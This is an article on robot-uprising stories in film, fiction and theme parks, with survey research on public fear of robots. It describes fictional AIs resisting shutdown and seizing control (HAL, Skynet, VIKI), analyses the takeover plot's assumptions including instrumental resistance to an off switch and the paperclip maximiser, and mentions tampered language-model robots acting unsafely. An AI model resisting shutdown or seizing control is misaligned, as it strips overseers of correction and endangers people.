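# Robot uprisings in film and theme parks, and what robotics researchers think of the takeover scenario

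## The robot-uprising story and the claims it makes

A robot uprising is a story in which robots turn on people, usually by physical force. The Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced both the story and the word "robot" in his play *R.U.R.* (1920). Film-makers have retold it ever since, most famously in *The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels, one of which led to a theme-park attraction, *Terminator 2: 3-D*. Many robot designers regard the story as fantasy. Some researchers, mostly in artificial intelligence (AI) rather than robotics, take seriously the idea that machines could one day seize control from humanity, though not necessarily by armed force. How far the public and the researchers disagree therefore depends on which event they mean, and everyday speech doesn't distinguish between several of them.

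### Robots, programs and the people who study them

A robot is a machine with a body that senses its surroundings and acts on them under computer control. A robotic vacuum cleaner is a robot because it detects walls and steers away from them. A humanoid robot has a roughly human shape, with a head, torso, arms, hands and usually legs. An AI program is software that does things people associate with intelligence, such as holding a conversation or recognising a face. Some AI programs control robots, but most have no body, including AI agents, which use software tools to pursue a task over many steps.

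According to *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes* (2011), the robots that households were buying at that time were mostly vacuum cleaners, lawn mowers, toys and hobby kits, none of which resembled the humanoids of popular culture.

Robotics researchers, or roboticists, design or study robots, and much of their work concerns physical problems with motors, batteries, balance and grip. AI researchers study or build artificial intelligence, usually as software, and may never handle a robot. The distinction matters because most surveys of "experts" on the future of AI sample AI researchers. Some people do both kinds of work. For example, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) asked in *SciFi-Benchmark* what language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce text) would decide if they controlled the robots of science fiction.

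An uprising also differs from a takeover, in which machines gain lasting control over humanity's future against its wishes. In *Westworld* (1973), robots turn on the guests at a single resort. This is an uprising but not a takeover, because the world outside carries on. A program that gained control of communications, money and weapons might achieve a takeover without any robots. Such a takeover would count as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An all-out nuclear war started by people alone would also count as one.

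Writers and film-makers mix these categories freely, and media debates about algorithms, data and humanoid robots add to the confusion, according to *Representations of Robots in Science Fiction Film Narratives*. Scholars who count fictional machines have mostly stopped trying to separate robots from AIs. Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, found the distinction pointless because the stories contain robots without bodies and AIs with them. Saffari, Hosseini and colleagues (2021), in *Does cinema form the future of robotics?*, define a fictional robot as any artificial entity that senses and acts using real or invented technology. Their list therefore includes Samantha, the disembodied voice a man falls in love with in *Her* (2013). Statistics about "film robots" often include software characters like her.

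### The story from 1920 to 2025

Stories about creations that escape their makers are older than robots. Osawa and colleagues point to the golem of Jewish folklore and to Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, whose monster kills his maker's family and friends. The public broadcaster KQED adds Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon*, which spends several chapters on self-replicating machines but barely touches on whether they might become conscious. H. G. Wells and Jules Verne filled their books with unorthodox devices but never considered that the devices might have desires.

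In Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, short for Rossum's Universal Robots, a company mass-produces artificial workers, who carry out a coordinated, worldwide massacre. As Osawa and colleagues note, Čapek imagined the robots as biological workers made by technology, not as machines in the modern sense. Popular Science's *Robots Are Evil* describes the last humans, besieged in the factory, arguing about why the robots revolted. Dr Gall, a company scientist, blames himself for making them more like people, after which they "became aware of their strength and now they hate us". Helena, who campaigns for the robots' rights, admits that she talked him into it because she was afraid of them. Busman, the commercial director, thinks the cause was not hatred but the company making too many robots. Both explanations have persisted: a humanlike mind with a grievance, and sheer numbers and momentum that nobody intended.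 Popular Science reads the whole play as an allegory of class war in which the robots stand for downtrodden workers, and complains that later generations took it for a forecast about machines.

Fritz Lang's silent film *Metropolis* (1927), among the first films to deal seriously with robots, can be read in a similar way. The World Economic Forum's *Return of the killer robots* suggests that the film's enslaved underclass reflects the social inequality of the 1920s more than it does future technology.

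By the 1940s the pattern was familiar enough for the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov to object to it. He used the term "Frankenstein complex" for the fear that artificial beings will turn against their makers. The term describes a habit of mind, but a fear held out of habit can still turn out to be right. Asimov's answer in his own stories was the Three Laws of Robotics, which rank a robot's duties. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with that rule. It must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the other duties. People have since proposed the Laws as a model for real codes of conduct, but Osawa and colleagues stress that they are a narrative device, and that most of the stories in *I, Robot* depend on behaviour that nobody could predict from the Laws alone.

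In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the threatening machine no longer has a human shape. HAL 9000 is a computer that runs a spaceship, speaks in a soothing voice and has orders to hide the mission's purpose from the crew. When two astronauts grow suspicious, HAL kills one outside the ship and refuses to let the other back in. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), a defence supercomputer tries to take over the world. Michael Crichton's *Westworld* returned to humanlike robots. The staff of its theme park have programmed robot gunslingers to put up a fight without really hurting anyone, but the guns are real and the software fails.

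*The Terminator* combined the two lines. Skynet, a computer network that runs the defence of the United States, starts a nuclear war and then hunts the survivors with robots. When the survivors organise, it sends a robot, played by Arnold Schwarzenegger, back in time to kill their leader's mother before he is born. *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) repeats the chase with the T-1000, a liquid-metal robot that can take the shape of any person, but Schwarzenegger's robot now protects the future leader, who is still a boy. From this film on, the most famous uprising series has a good robot at its centre. KQED counts six films, a television series and two web series in the franchise, and puts the death toll of the fictional war at three billion.

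In *The Matrix* (1999), the machines have already won the war and taken over completely, and most of the violence on screen is part of the resistance to them. They use the heat and electrical activity of human bodies as a source of energy, and use a simulated world to keep people from knowing it. *I, Robot* (2004) borrows Asimov's title and Laws for the kind of plot he disliked. Thousands of household robots rebel, all controlled by VIKI, a central AI that tries to take over the city.

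*Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025) has no robots. Its villain, the Entity, is an all-knowing AI program that threatens to cause a nuclear holocaust. *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, an article in the film-data newsletter Stat Significant, complains that the heroes spend scene after scene discussing the Entity's plan to give shape to a formless villain. That difficulty may explain why the genre relies so heavily on metal skeletons, which a camera can follow down a corridor. The choice to give machines bodies may reflect what works on screen more than what people believe about machines.

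### Taking the Terminator plot apart

In the first film, Kyle Reese, a soldier from the future, explains Skynet's history in a few lines. The defence network "got smart", came to see all people as a threat, not just those on the enemy's side, and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them. In the second film, we learn that the operators panicked and tried to switch Skynet off, and that it launched its missiles in response. The story depends on four assumptions, which are quite different in kind.

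In the uprising story, the system acquires goals of its own. Engineers built Skynet to run a defence network, but it ends up wanting to survive. Popular Science asks why anyone would turn a program for firing missiles quickly into something close to a human mind. It quotes the roboticist and novelist Daniel H. Wilson, who says that an AI typically has a very limited set of inputs and outputs, such as a program that reads a car's motion sensor and decides when to brake. Around 2014, Wilson called a walking, talking AI "very fanciful". That part of the objection has weakened, since Sermanet and colleagues already describe robots run by language models as commercial products. The part about goals remains open, because a program can converse fluently without having goals of its own.

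This assumption also has a version in which the machine never awakens. Sermanet and colleagues include in their collection the paperclip maximiser from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, an imaginary AI told to optimise the production of paperclips. It could turn every available atom, including those in human bodies, into paperclips. It feels neither fear nor hatred, and people gave it its goal. The reasoning is similar to Busman's. An argument that machines will never come to hate us therefore addresses Dr Gall's version but not the paperclip case.

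In the uprising story, the system resists shutdown. Skynet resists because it fears death, as a person would. HAL turns on the crew after reading their lips and learning that they may disconnect it. A machine could also resist without fear. Whatever its task, it cannot finish once somebody has switched it off, so a sufficiently capable planner might treat the off switch as an obstacle. Asimov addressed a version of this problem by ranking his robots' duty to protect themselves last, below obedience. Whether engineers can build such a ranking into a real system is a technical question that the films don't help answer.

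In the story, the system commands weapons. The military makes the decisive mistake before Skynet does anything wrong, by giving it control of a nuclear arsenal and designing it to work without human input. A real device can command weapons without having the fictional system's other features. An autonomous weapon, which campaigners call a "killer robot", selects and attacks targets without a person deciding on each attack, and it needs no wishes of its own to do so. *WarGames* (1983) makes the point with almost no malice in the plot. A teenager challenges what he thinks is a games company's computer to a round of "global thermonuclear war". The computer is actually part of the Pentagon's defence network, and it nearly starts a real nuclear war because nobody has told it that this is a game.

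The story assumes that the system can build and maintain an army. That requires mining ore, generating power, making parts and repairing what breaks, all of which Skynet does in the film after the bombs have fallen. Popular Science lists managing resources and mass-producing infantry, saboteurs and aircraft among the skills that the story simply assumes its villain has. Of the story's assumptions, this is the one roboticists are best qualified to judge, and also the one that a takeover by software could most easily do without. The Entity, for example, has no factories and needs people to keep their networks and missiles running.

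A further premise is that the machines are all on one side. Wilson says AIs "do not form a natural class" because different people build them on different designs for different problems, and he sees no reason why they should combine. His novel *Robogenesis* has many AIs, which vary in how much interest they take in human beings. In *Terminator 2*, too, one machine fights another.

The full plot needs all four assumptions to hold, so it can be no more probable than the least probable of them. If each had an even chance and they were independent, the probability of the whole plot would be one in sixteen. The joint probability would be higher than that because the assumptions are not really independent. A system with stubborn goals is more likely to resist shutdown, and one that commands weapons is more likely to succeed. This estimate applies only to the film's plot. Showing that no computer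 could run an unattended robot factory would refute *The Terminator*, but it would be little evidence against a takeover in which people still run the factories.

### How often the machine is the enemy

The counts suggest that film portrayals of robots are closer to evenly split between hostile and non-hostile, although the researchers counted different things and every measure has flaws. If hostile machines dominated, people who took their picture of robots from films would get a lopsided one.

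In the largest but roughest count, Stat Significant trained a model to find films with an AI character in more than 24,000 Wikipedia plot summaries and label that character friend or foe. AI appears in nearly 15 percent of this decade's mainstream films, after rises in the 1980s and from the 2010s on. It is a villain about half the time, a share that has stayed roughly constant for seventy years. The article has not been peer reviewed and doesn't report how often the model's labels agree with a human reader's, so the steady 50 percent deserves some caution. It does fit the findings of Oliveira and Yadollahi, whose coders reviewed 34 popular films and franchises with social robots (robots that interact with people). They found portrayals at two extremes, very sociable or violent and destructive, with the sociable kind slightly more common. Relations between people and robots also tended to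 be either friendly or antagonistic.

Saffari and colleagues looked at 134 films, chosen mainly for their current popularity and all rated above 5 on IMDb, and tagged the 108 distinct robots in them by hand. Of the 59 robots in servant or assistant roles, 49 stayed loyal to their owners and ten did not. That 83 percent loyalty rate covers only servants and assistants, so it does not show that 83 percent of all film robots are friendly. The study classes the machines that people remember from uprising films, such as the T-1000, as soldiers. In about 15 percent of the films, a robot starts as a servant and leaves the job, but leaving does not necessarily mean it is hostile. The examples are Andrew of *Bicentennial Man* (1999), who wants to become human, and Sonny, the sympathetic robot of *I, Robot*.

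Written fiction looks friendlier still. Osawa and colleagues, with critics and writers from the Japanese association of science fiction authors, picked 115 fictional AIs and had two experts score each in five steps on traits such as friendliness. The two agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). The software then sorted the AIs into four groups:

| Group | Example | Number of AIs | Mean friendliness (0 to 1) |
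| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human-like characters | Astro Boy's Atom | 46 | 0.84 |
| Infrastructure | Skynet | 25 | 0.82 |
| Buddies, often vehicles | HAL 9000 | 26 | 0.56 |
| Simple machines | the Robot Mother of "The Mechanical Mice" | 18 | 0.58 |

The average, weighted by group size, is about 0.73. Skynet is unusual for its type, since most fictional AIs that run buildings and networks are friendly towards people. But only seven of the 115 AIs first appeared in films, and the experts chose the 115 for diversity, influence and originality, so the result describes what authors have imagined rather than what audiences have seen.

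Two other studies find more hostility, but much of the difference comes from their methods. In *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025) collected the synopses of 113 films about AI, 565 pages in all, and ran them through software that groups passages by shared vocabulary. They labeled the biggest group "antagonist"; it held 27 percent of the passages the software could classify. A group they called "support" held 22 percent. These are shares of text, so films with longer synopses count for more. The words that mark the "antagonist" group, such as "grab", "door", "shoot", "gun" and "truck", are typical of chase scenes. *The Matrix* and *Colossus*, in which machines rule or try to rule the world, land in other groups because their synopses mention telephones and presidents. The 27 percent is therefore a better measure of how much of the text describes chases and gunfights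 than of how hostile the AIs are.

Sermanet and colleagues studied the decisions of fictional machines rather than their characters. They had a language model recall key moments in 824 works, including films, television series, novels and 95 scientific books, in which a robot or AI chose well or badly, and they asked people which choices they would want the machine to make. On a small set of 51 questions with human labels, only 21.2 percent of the fictional machines' choices matched what people wanted. Writers rarely build a climactic scene around a robot that quietly does the right thing, so a low figure is to be expected. The model also worked from memory and made mistakes. Its account of Skynet had the machine attacking to preserve life on the planet, but in the film Skynet sees people as a threat to itself, an error that Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge. A current language model, given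 the same questions without special rules, agreed with people 79.4 percent of the time. The comparison is between actions in a plot and answers to a questionnaire, and such answers are weak evidence of how a robot would behave.

Friendly robots are easy to find in film, and some are as famous as the villains. Robby the Robot in *Forbidden Planet* (1956) cooks, drives and carries things, and short-circuits when ordered to harm a man. *Star Wars* (1977) has hostile robots too, as Science Fiction Filmsite points out, but its best-known robots, R2-D2 and C-3PO, are the heroes' companions. The waste compactor in *WALL-E* (2008) finds a living plant on a ruined Earth and keeps it safe, which leads to humanity's return. The inflatable nurse Baymax in *Big Hero 6* (2014) and the robot heroine of *The Wild Robot* (2024) are friendly too.

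Most of these counts rest on Western films. Saffari and colleagues regret that nearly all of their films were in English and that most came from the United States and Western Europe, and they call the absence of Japanese animation a huge drawback. Its absence probably affects the balance of good and evil robots in the counts. Bartneck (2004), in *From Fiction to Science*, observes that good fights evil in Japanese manga films as in Western ones, but that the two sides are not neatly divided into humans and robots.

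The robot stories people remember are less even-handed than the films as a whole. In interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, specialists most often named *The Terminator*, then HAL, as shaping the public idea of AI, and the associations with humanlike robots were mainly negative. One interviewee from the arts and humanities described the embodied servant or killer as "a very common and very problematic narrative". An average over thousands of films is a poor guide to the few that people remember. Finding out whether those few make anyone more afraid takes experiments and surveys, because counting plots can't show it.

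### Three ways for the public and researchers to disagree

An uprising is only one of the fears that people have about intelligent machines. *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* draws on 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and identifies four hopes, each paired with a fear. People hope for much longer lives but fear losing their identity, and they hope for a life free of work but fear becoming redundant. They hope that machines will satisfy their desires but fear that people will then have no use for one another. They also hope to gain dominance through machines but fear that the machines will rise up against them.

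The public and the researchers may disagree about how likely a robot takeover is, but that gap can only be measured if both groups have the same event in mind. Suppose a respondent pictures the T-800 and gives it a 1 percent chance, while a researcher pictures an AI program loose in the world's computer networks and gives that 10 percent. Their answers don't contradict each other, and each might accept the other's figure.

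People may instead disagree about how soon it could happen. Two people can agree that machines will probably take control some day, but if one expects it within twenty years and the other within five hundred, they will want very different things from their governments. In practice, people mix the question of how likely a takeover is with the question of when it would happen. In 2019, the World Economic Forum reported, Edward Grefenstette, a research scientist at Facebook AI Research, told the BBC that talk of the dangers of human-level AI "and its imminence" concerned "an unrealistic prospect", because progress still came in very specific skills within controlled domains. His reason bears mostly on timing, and general-purpose language models have since weakened it. Someone who agreed with him in 2019 could have changed their mind about the date but not about the eventual outcome.

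Or the gap may concern which danger matters most. A roboticist who finds the uprising silly may worry a great deal about autonomous weapons. Sermanet and colleagues cite another possible worry, the finding that commercial robots controlled by language models can behave unsafely after someone tampers with them. Osawa and colleagues would rather have the public read *Beatless*, a novel by one of their co-authors, Satoshi Hase, than think about Skynet again. In the novel, a networked AI uses a pleasing humanoid to steer people by persuasion. A poll on whether people worry about robots and a survey of AI researchers on human extinction can thus produce the same percentage while measuring fears of different things.

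## Theme-park and live attractions with robots

Theme-park designers have tried to make audiences feel closer to a robot uprising than they do in a cinema, most ambitiously in *Terminator 2: 3-D*, which Universal opened in three of its parks. The show combined live actors, mechanical robots and a 12-minute 3-D film, and it treated visitors as guests at a company presentation that goes wrong. James Cameron, who made the first two *Terminator* films, directed part of the 3-D film and brought back the original cast. Some roboticists have built public exhibits where visitors drive the robots, and unlike the theme parks, they have published measurements of what visitors thought.

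### Inside *Terminator 2: 3-D*

Universal first asked the attraction designer Gary Goddard for an ordinary stunt show. He told moore (2012) in *T2 3D* that the film seemed impossible to stage because it was all chases. He solved this by starting with a robot demonstration at Cyberdyne, the company that builds Skynet in the films, which goes "haywire" with the audience in the middle. A Terminator then arrives from the future to save them.

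The story began in an outer room, where an actress playing a Cyberdyne spokeswoman welcomed visitors and showed them videos about the company's robots. According to the science fiction blog Starloggers, Sarah Connor and her son John, the future resistance leader, interrupted the video to warn everyone about Cyberdyne. The spokeswoman dismissed the warning and led the visitors into the theatre, which put them in the position of the people in the films who hear about the danger and carry on.

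The 3-D glasses were part of the story. The Studio Tour, a website about Universal's Hollywood park, calls them "safety visors", which gave visitors a reason to wear them at a weapons demonstration. Robot soldiers called T-70s stood along the theatre walls beside the seats and showed off their firepower, so the threat came from the sides of the room as well as the stage. The T-70s were animatronics, mechanical figures that perform programmed movements.

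Actors playing the Connors then ran in and stopped the demonstration. On the screen, the Cyberdyne logo turned into the liquid-metal T-1000, and a live actor stepped out in its place and killed the spokeswoman. According to a recollection on Starloggers, the audience enjoyed her death. Schwarzenegger's Terminator came to the rescue on a motorcycle, appearing to ride out of the film. During the fight, the live actors kept their faces hidden while overhead monitors showed the film stars.

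According to The Studio Tour, performers got through the central screen by two concealed openings. The screen sat in a moving frame, which lifted to let someone through and dropped at once to hide the gap. The motorcycle ran on a computer-controlled track because it had to come through at exactly the same place and moment in every show.

The Terminator then took John back through the screen into the future, and the show continued on film. It showed people and machines still at war in a ruined landscape at night. For the final part, the picture spread across three screens with a combined width of 150 feet, according to AWN's *T2-3D*, and filled much of the audience's view. Inside Skynet's headquarters, the heroes met the T-1,000,000, a giant metal spider with tentacles. John escaped to the present, while the Terminator stayed behind to destroy the spider and Skynet's core. As they exploded,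 the seats dropped, a cloud of steam and nitrogen covered the audience, and a spray of water represented the remains of the liquid-metal robot.

These effects startled and sprayed visitors and put them close to the uprising, but visitors couldn't fight, switch anything off or change the ending. The show's message about robots was mixed. It ended with Sarah Connor praising the robot that had sacrificed itself, and its most foolish human was a saleswoman for a defence company, so visitors could have left thinking better of robots and worse of weapons manufacturers.

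The film alone cost $24 million, according to Glenn (2017), in *Terminator 2*, or about $2 million a minute. Park Lore's *T2 3-D* puts the reported cost of the whole production at somewhere between $36 million and $60 million. No version still runs. Theatrecrafts' *Terminator 2:3D* gives these dates:

| Park | Opened | Closed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Universal Studios Florida | 27 April 1996 | 8 October 2017 |
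| Universal Studios Hollywood | 6 May 1999 | 31 December 2012 |
| Universal Studios Japan | 31 March 2001 | 14 September 2020 |

Laughing Place's *Universal Studios Japan Announces the Closure of The Amazing Adventures of Spider-Man* (2023) confirms that the park had made the Japanese closure permanent by May of that year. The closure was supposed to be temporary, and some fan pages still list that version as open.

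### Did the show frighten people?

The show frightened some children. For the article *Scaring Up Fun and Fears*, a Los Angeles Times reporter met families leaving the Hollywood version when it opened in 1999. An eight-year-old girl from Nottingham was close to tears and said that something had blown up in her face and "felt like it was going to hurt me". An attendant had told her parents the show wasn't scary. Another visitor said his son had grabbed his hand and wouldn't let go. But a man who had taken his three-year-old daughter thought it was a little loud and not too violent, and many people, especially teenagers, loved it.

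Universal's executives conceded the show might not suit children under eight, but attendants were encouraging parents to bring toddlers that same day. The president of the Hollywood park said the Florida version had drawn no criticism in three years. TouringPlans, a guide for park visitors, later warned families about the shooting and explosions, and advised anyone who disliked the seat drop to ask for a stationary seat.

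The newspaper's interviews are anecdotes from a single day, two and a half weeks after the school shooting in Littleton, Colorado, when American newspapers and politicians were arguing about violence in entertainment. Parents likewise objected to violence in the show, including a shotgun fired at close range and an actress choked on stage. None of the people quoted said the show had made them afraid of robots, and a similar show about gangsters might have upset the same children.

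The newspaper, fan histories and visitor guides contain no measurements of lasting fear. To measure it, a researcher would have to question visitors before the show, right after it and some weeks later, and compare their answers with those of people who had seen an equally loud show without robots. Without such a comparison, we can't tell from the tears at the exit whether the attraction changed anyone's view of real machines.

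Scholars have focused more on how such attractions affect the senses. Ndalianis (2000), in *Baroque Perceptual Regimes*, compares them with seventeenth-century painted ceilings, where figures seem to tumble out of their frames into the viewer's space. Her main example is Universal's Spider-Man ride, which has comic-book villains instead of robots. When Dr Octopus attacks with fire on the screen, riders feel heat and smell smoke. *Terminator 2: 3-D* used the same method when it accompanied the film's last explosion with falling seats and spray.

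Ndalianis admits that she screamed on the ride "with horror – and a perverse sense of joy". She argues that the pleasure depends on people eventually recognising the illusion and admiring the designers' skill. If that is right, fear in a theme park may differ from fear of a real danger, because visitors spend part of the experience wondering how the trick works. But her evidence is her own close reading of one ride. She did not survey the other passengers, and some, such as frightened children, may not have admired the effects.

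### Other robots in the parks

Universal later built rides based on *Transformers*, first in Singapore and then in Hollywood. Giant robots fight on both sides of the story, so riders again have robot protectors as well as robot enemies. This suits a park that wants to frighten visitors and also sell them toy robots.

Real robots can also supply the thrill directly. Brendan Walker, who designs and studies thrill rides, notes that an industrial robot arm can move a passenger in more ways than a conventional rollercoaster can. He also imagined an AI program deciding how scared each rider should be, and wondered whether people would trust a computer with that decision as they trust a human operator. This unease comes from giving up control for a few minutes to a machine that is doing what its designers intended, and has little to do with an uprising.

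Other parks have used robots to make people more comfortable with them. In 2011, the developers of Robot Land, a planned theme park and research institute in South Korea, intended to have robots serve food and check tickets, and its chief executive hoped the rides would help visitors better understand the technology. Disney has let small two-legged robots, modelled on *Star Wars* droids, walk among guests in its parks. Guests see these robots move freely at close range, but as friendly characters with staff nearby, so the experience is quite different from meeting an unfamiliar robot in the street.

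### What happens when visitors take the controls

The best measurements of a public robot attraction come from a free exhibition that the RAI Institute, a robotics research organisation in Massachusetts, ran for ten weeks in an American shopping mall in summer 2025. The institute ran it partly to find out how the public feels about dealing with robots. The main attraction, Drive-a-Spot, let people steer Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, around a small obstacle course. The staff dressed the course as a factory, home, hospital or disaster scene, and changed the theme every two or three weeks.

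Park, Van de Zande and colleagues (2026), in *Pop-Up Encounters with Spot*, analysed questionnaires from 753 drivers aged eight and over. Before and after driving, people rated how comfortable they would feel if they encountered a robot in each of five settings, and how well Spot would work there. Both scales ran from 1 to 5. A typical drive lasted only three and a half minutes, but average ratings rose in every setting:

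| Setting | Comfort before | Change | Suitability before | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factory | 4.03 | +0.21 | 4.02 | +0.15 |
| Office | 3.66 | +0.19 | 3.41 | +0.29 |
| Outdoors or disaster | 3.42 | +0.46 | 4.20 | +0.08 |
| Hospital | 3.39 | +0.23 | 3.32 | +0.22 |
| Home | 3.31 | +0.21 | 3.23 | +0.33 |

All the increases were statistically significant, but most were small. The changes in comfort varied a lot between people, with a standard deviation of about one point. In every setting except the disaster scene, the figures are only possible if some drivers became less comfortable.

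People already thought that Spot would do well in a disaster, but they weren't especially keen to meet a robot there. Park and colleagues suggest that images of four-legged robots in police and military work may explain why. That is plausible, but they didn't ask drivers what they were picturing. Driving Spot raised comfort most in the disaster setting, by almost half a point.

After driving Spot, a large, agile robot, for a few minutes, 73.9 percent of volunteers said they felt excited, 12.2 percent nervous and only 4.8 percent scared. The researchers asked about these feelings only afterwards, so the results don't show whether driving Spot reduced anyone's fear.

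Several limitations make it hard to conclude much more from the results. The drivers had chosen to take part, and people who are afraid of robots probably wouldn't. The study had no comparison group, so some of the rise may have come from the drivers' enjoyment of the outing or their wish to please the staff who had just helped them. Three of the five authors worked for the institute that ran the exhibition. The questionnaire had to be short, so it couldn't use established instruments such as the Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale, which measures unease with robots. The study also did not question the drivers again a month later.

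Even if the improvement lasted, its cause would be unclear. Visitors may have become more comfortable because they controlled Spot, or simply because they were near it. The driver held the controller and a staff member had an emergency stop, whereas in the uprising story nobody can switch the machine off. People who had watched others drive while they queued started with comfort ratings no different from those of people who hadn't. This is only weak evidence that control mattered, because the researchers did not assign anyone to watch or not to watch. To separate the two effects, they would need to let some visitors drive and have others stand beside a Spot that moved on its own.

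An earlier British exhibit did have a comparison group, and its results were less encouraging about changing visitors' minds in a short visit. *Robots in the Danger Zone* (Robb, Ahmad and colleagues, 2020) describes the exhibit, which the team built for the Royal Society's 2019 summer exhibition to show how robots could take over dangerous work on offshore energy platforms. Visitors steered toy-sized robots in place of industrial machines, which safety rules kept out of the hall. They could also try to disrupt a robot working on its own, to see that such machines have limits.

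The team collected 426 short quizzes from visitors to the exhibit and people who hadn't seen it. Each participant looked at a picture of an inspection job, chose a suitable robot and sensor, judged how dangerous the job was for a person, and predicted who would be doing it in ten to fifteen years. Visitors scored 0.63 out of 1 on choosing the robot and the others scored 0.53, but the difference was not statistically significant. The two groups scored almost the same on choosing the sensor. Robb and colleagues suspect that the quiz tested facts the exhibit hadn't taught.

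Visitors' opinions about future work changed for only one of the four pictured jobs, and the paper is inconsistent about the direction. The results section reports that, after seeing the exhibit, most age groups thought humans were more likely to still be doing that job, but the discussion reports the opposite. The paper also concludes that the exhibit did not sway older people, although the over-54s' average rating for that job rose from 1.33 to 3.20 on a five-point scale. Visitors were split across several age groups and four pictures, so some averages come from very few people, and the evidence for a difference between generations is weak. The quiz had no question about fear of robots, and a visitor could have answered everything correctly while still expecting a robot takeover.

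## Does watching robot films make people more afraid?

Watching robot films doesn't seem to make people more nervous about dealing with robots. In several surveys, the people who had seen or could remember the most robot films were the least anxious. However, some evidence links knowing hostile film robots to the more specific belief that robots will one day threaten humanity. Most of this evidence comes from surveys that questioned people only once, and film fans differ from other people in ways that could explain the results. There have been fewer experiments, and most used friendly stories or brief reminders of films, so they don't test the effect of watching an uprising.

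### How a film could change what people fear

Fear could build up through repetition. In 1976, the communication researchers George Gerbner and Larry Gross argued that television repeated the same symbols to so many people that it was probably the main source of their shared beliefs. They called this process cultivation. *Optimus Primed* (Banks, 2020) explains how cultivation might work for robots. Someone who has often seen silver, humanoid robots on screen comes to expect robots to look that way. If those robots were usually violent, the viewer also comes to associate them with violence. Meeting a real silver humanoid then brings violence to mind, even though the robot has given no sign that it would harm anyone.

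However, cultivation depends on everything a person watches, and by most counts no more than half of film portrayals show hostile machines. Viewers who absorbed the average message would become ambivalent about robots rather than afraid of them.

A single vivid film might also be enough to make people more afraid. People tend to judge an event more likely when they can easily think of an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic, and *The Terminator* gives almost everyone an example of a robot uprising. But people can easily picture something without believing it will happen. Vicsek and Pinter (2026) designed the interviews for *Envisioning AI futures* to separate the two. They asked 60 students in Budapest, none of them in technical subjects, to imagine a very bad and a very good future with robots and AI, however unlikely, and in another part of the interview asked what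 they actually expected.

The students readily described bad futures, often taken from films. Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction without prompting, and about a third used a film's title as shorthand for a whole scenario. One student's entire description of a bad future was "Like the Matrix!" Their good futures were vaguer and mostly about convenience, such as robots that wash the dishes. Most students thought the film scenarios were unlikely or at least a hundred years away. Two considered science fiction highly realistic, and six called it entirely unrealistic. Students usually thought that films exaggerate a real problem. A few found the films so negative that they became more positive about AI in reaction.

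For these students, films shaped what they could imagine more than what they expected. The sample was small, young and educated, and an interviewer who asks for a terrible future with robots is almost inviting a film reference. But an experiment in *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) also suggests that stories affect what comes to mind. The researchers asked people what harm healthcare AI might do and sorted the answers into 17 types. Among people who had read no story, three types (worse health, loss of a service and invasion of privacy) made up 79 percent of the answers.

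Other participants read a story, and some of them also discussed it. The researchers measured the spread of each group's answers using Shannon entropy, which is higher when answers are divided more evenly among more types of harm. It was 2.33 without a story, 2.93 with a story and 3.70 with a story and discussion. In bits, those values correspond to about five, eight and thirteen equally common types. The stories helped people think of more dangers, but entropy doesn't measure whether people were more afraid of any of them.

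Films may also matter because people have little other information about robots. In *Great Expectations?* (2019), Horstmann and Krämer surveyed 433 adults with a European background. While 61 percent had dealt with a robotic vacuum cleaner or lawn mower, only 11 percent had dealt with a social robot. On average, participants remembered nine of the 25 fictional robots on a list. Horstmann and Krämer reason that people who meet a stranger look for any information that makes that person more predictable, and that they do the same with an unfamiliar kind of machine.

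If films stand in for experience people lack, their influence should weaken as people gain that experience. Vicsek and Pinter saw signs of this. They held half of their interviews in 2021–22, before the chatbot ChatGPT was released, and half in 2024–25. Students interviewed later relied less on films and talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions. But some of them took the chatbot's fluency as a sign that the films had been partly right.

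### What the questionnaires measure

In the Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale (NARS), people rate each of a list of statements on a five-point scale, and a higher total means a more negative attitude. The scale has three parts, which cover interacting with robots, their influence on society, and emotions in dealing with them. Paraphrased, three of the statements are that the person would feel nervous just standing in front of a robot, that robots will dominate society, and that the person would feel uneasy if robots really had emotions.

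The total combines fears that people can have separately. Someone can find robots awkward to deal with without ever having thought about an uprising, or expect an uprising in two hundred years and still be happy to have a robot in the kitchen.

Horstmann and Krämer measured the two kinds of fear separately. They measured general anxiety with 13 statements from another standard questionnaire, such as "I don't know why, but humanoid robots scare me". To measure the belief that robots will become a threat, they wrote 12 statements based on common science fiction plots, such as "Robots will try to free themselves from humans". Films were related to the two kinds of fear in different ways.

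### Surveys of people who know robot films

*Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them* (Riek, Adams and Robinson, 2011) surveyed 287 people, using an 11-statement version of NARS and asking which of twelve robot films they had seen. The researchers recruited 132 of them in June 2010 at Secret Cinema, a London event where people in costume explore a film's sets before watching it. The film was *Blade Runner*. The researchers had brought a robot that copied people's facial expressions, but visitors filled in the questionnaire before entering its room. The other 155 answered online a few months later.

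People who had seen more of the films were less negative about robots. The correlation was −0.28, so the number of films seen accounts for about 8 percent of the variation in scores. Riek and colleagues compare this with the theory that contact with an unfamiliar group improves attitudes towards it. The shoppers who drove Spot also became slightly more comfortable with robots, though their contact was with a real robot rather than robots on film.

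Riek and colleagues found no significant link between people's attitudes to robots and having seen any of the films they classed as negative about robots, which made up half their list and included *The Terminator* and *2001*. People who had seen *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* or *WALL-E* tended to have slightly better attitudes, but the evidence for these three effects is weak. Twelve independent tests at the usual significance threshold have a 46 percent chance of producing at least one false positive, so researchers normally apply a stricter threshold to each test. Riek and colleagues describe their tests as corrected in this way, but the test statistics they report only just meet the usual threshold, and none of the three would meet one adjusted for twelve films.

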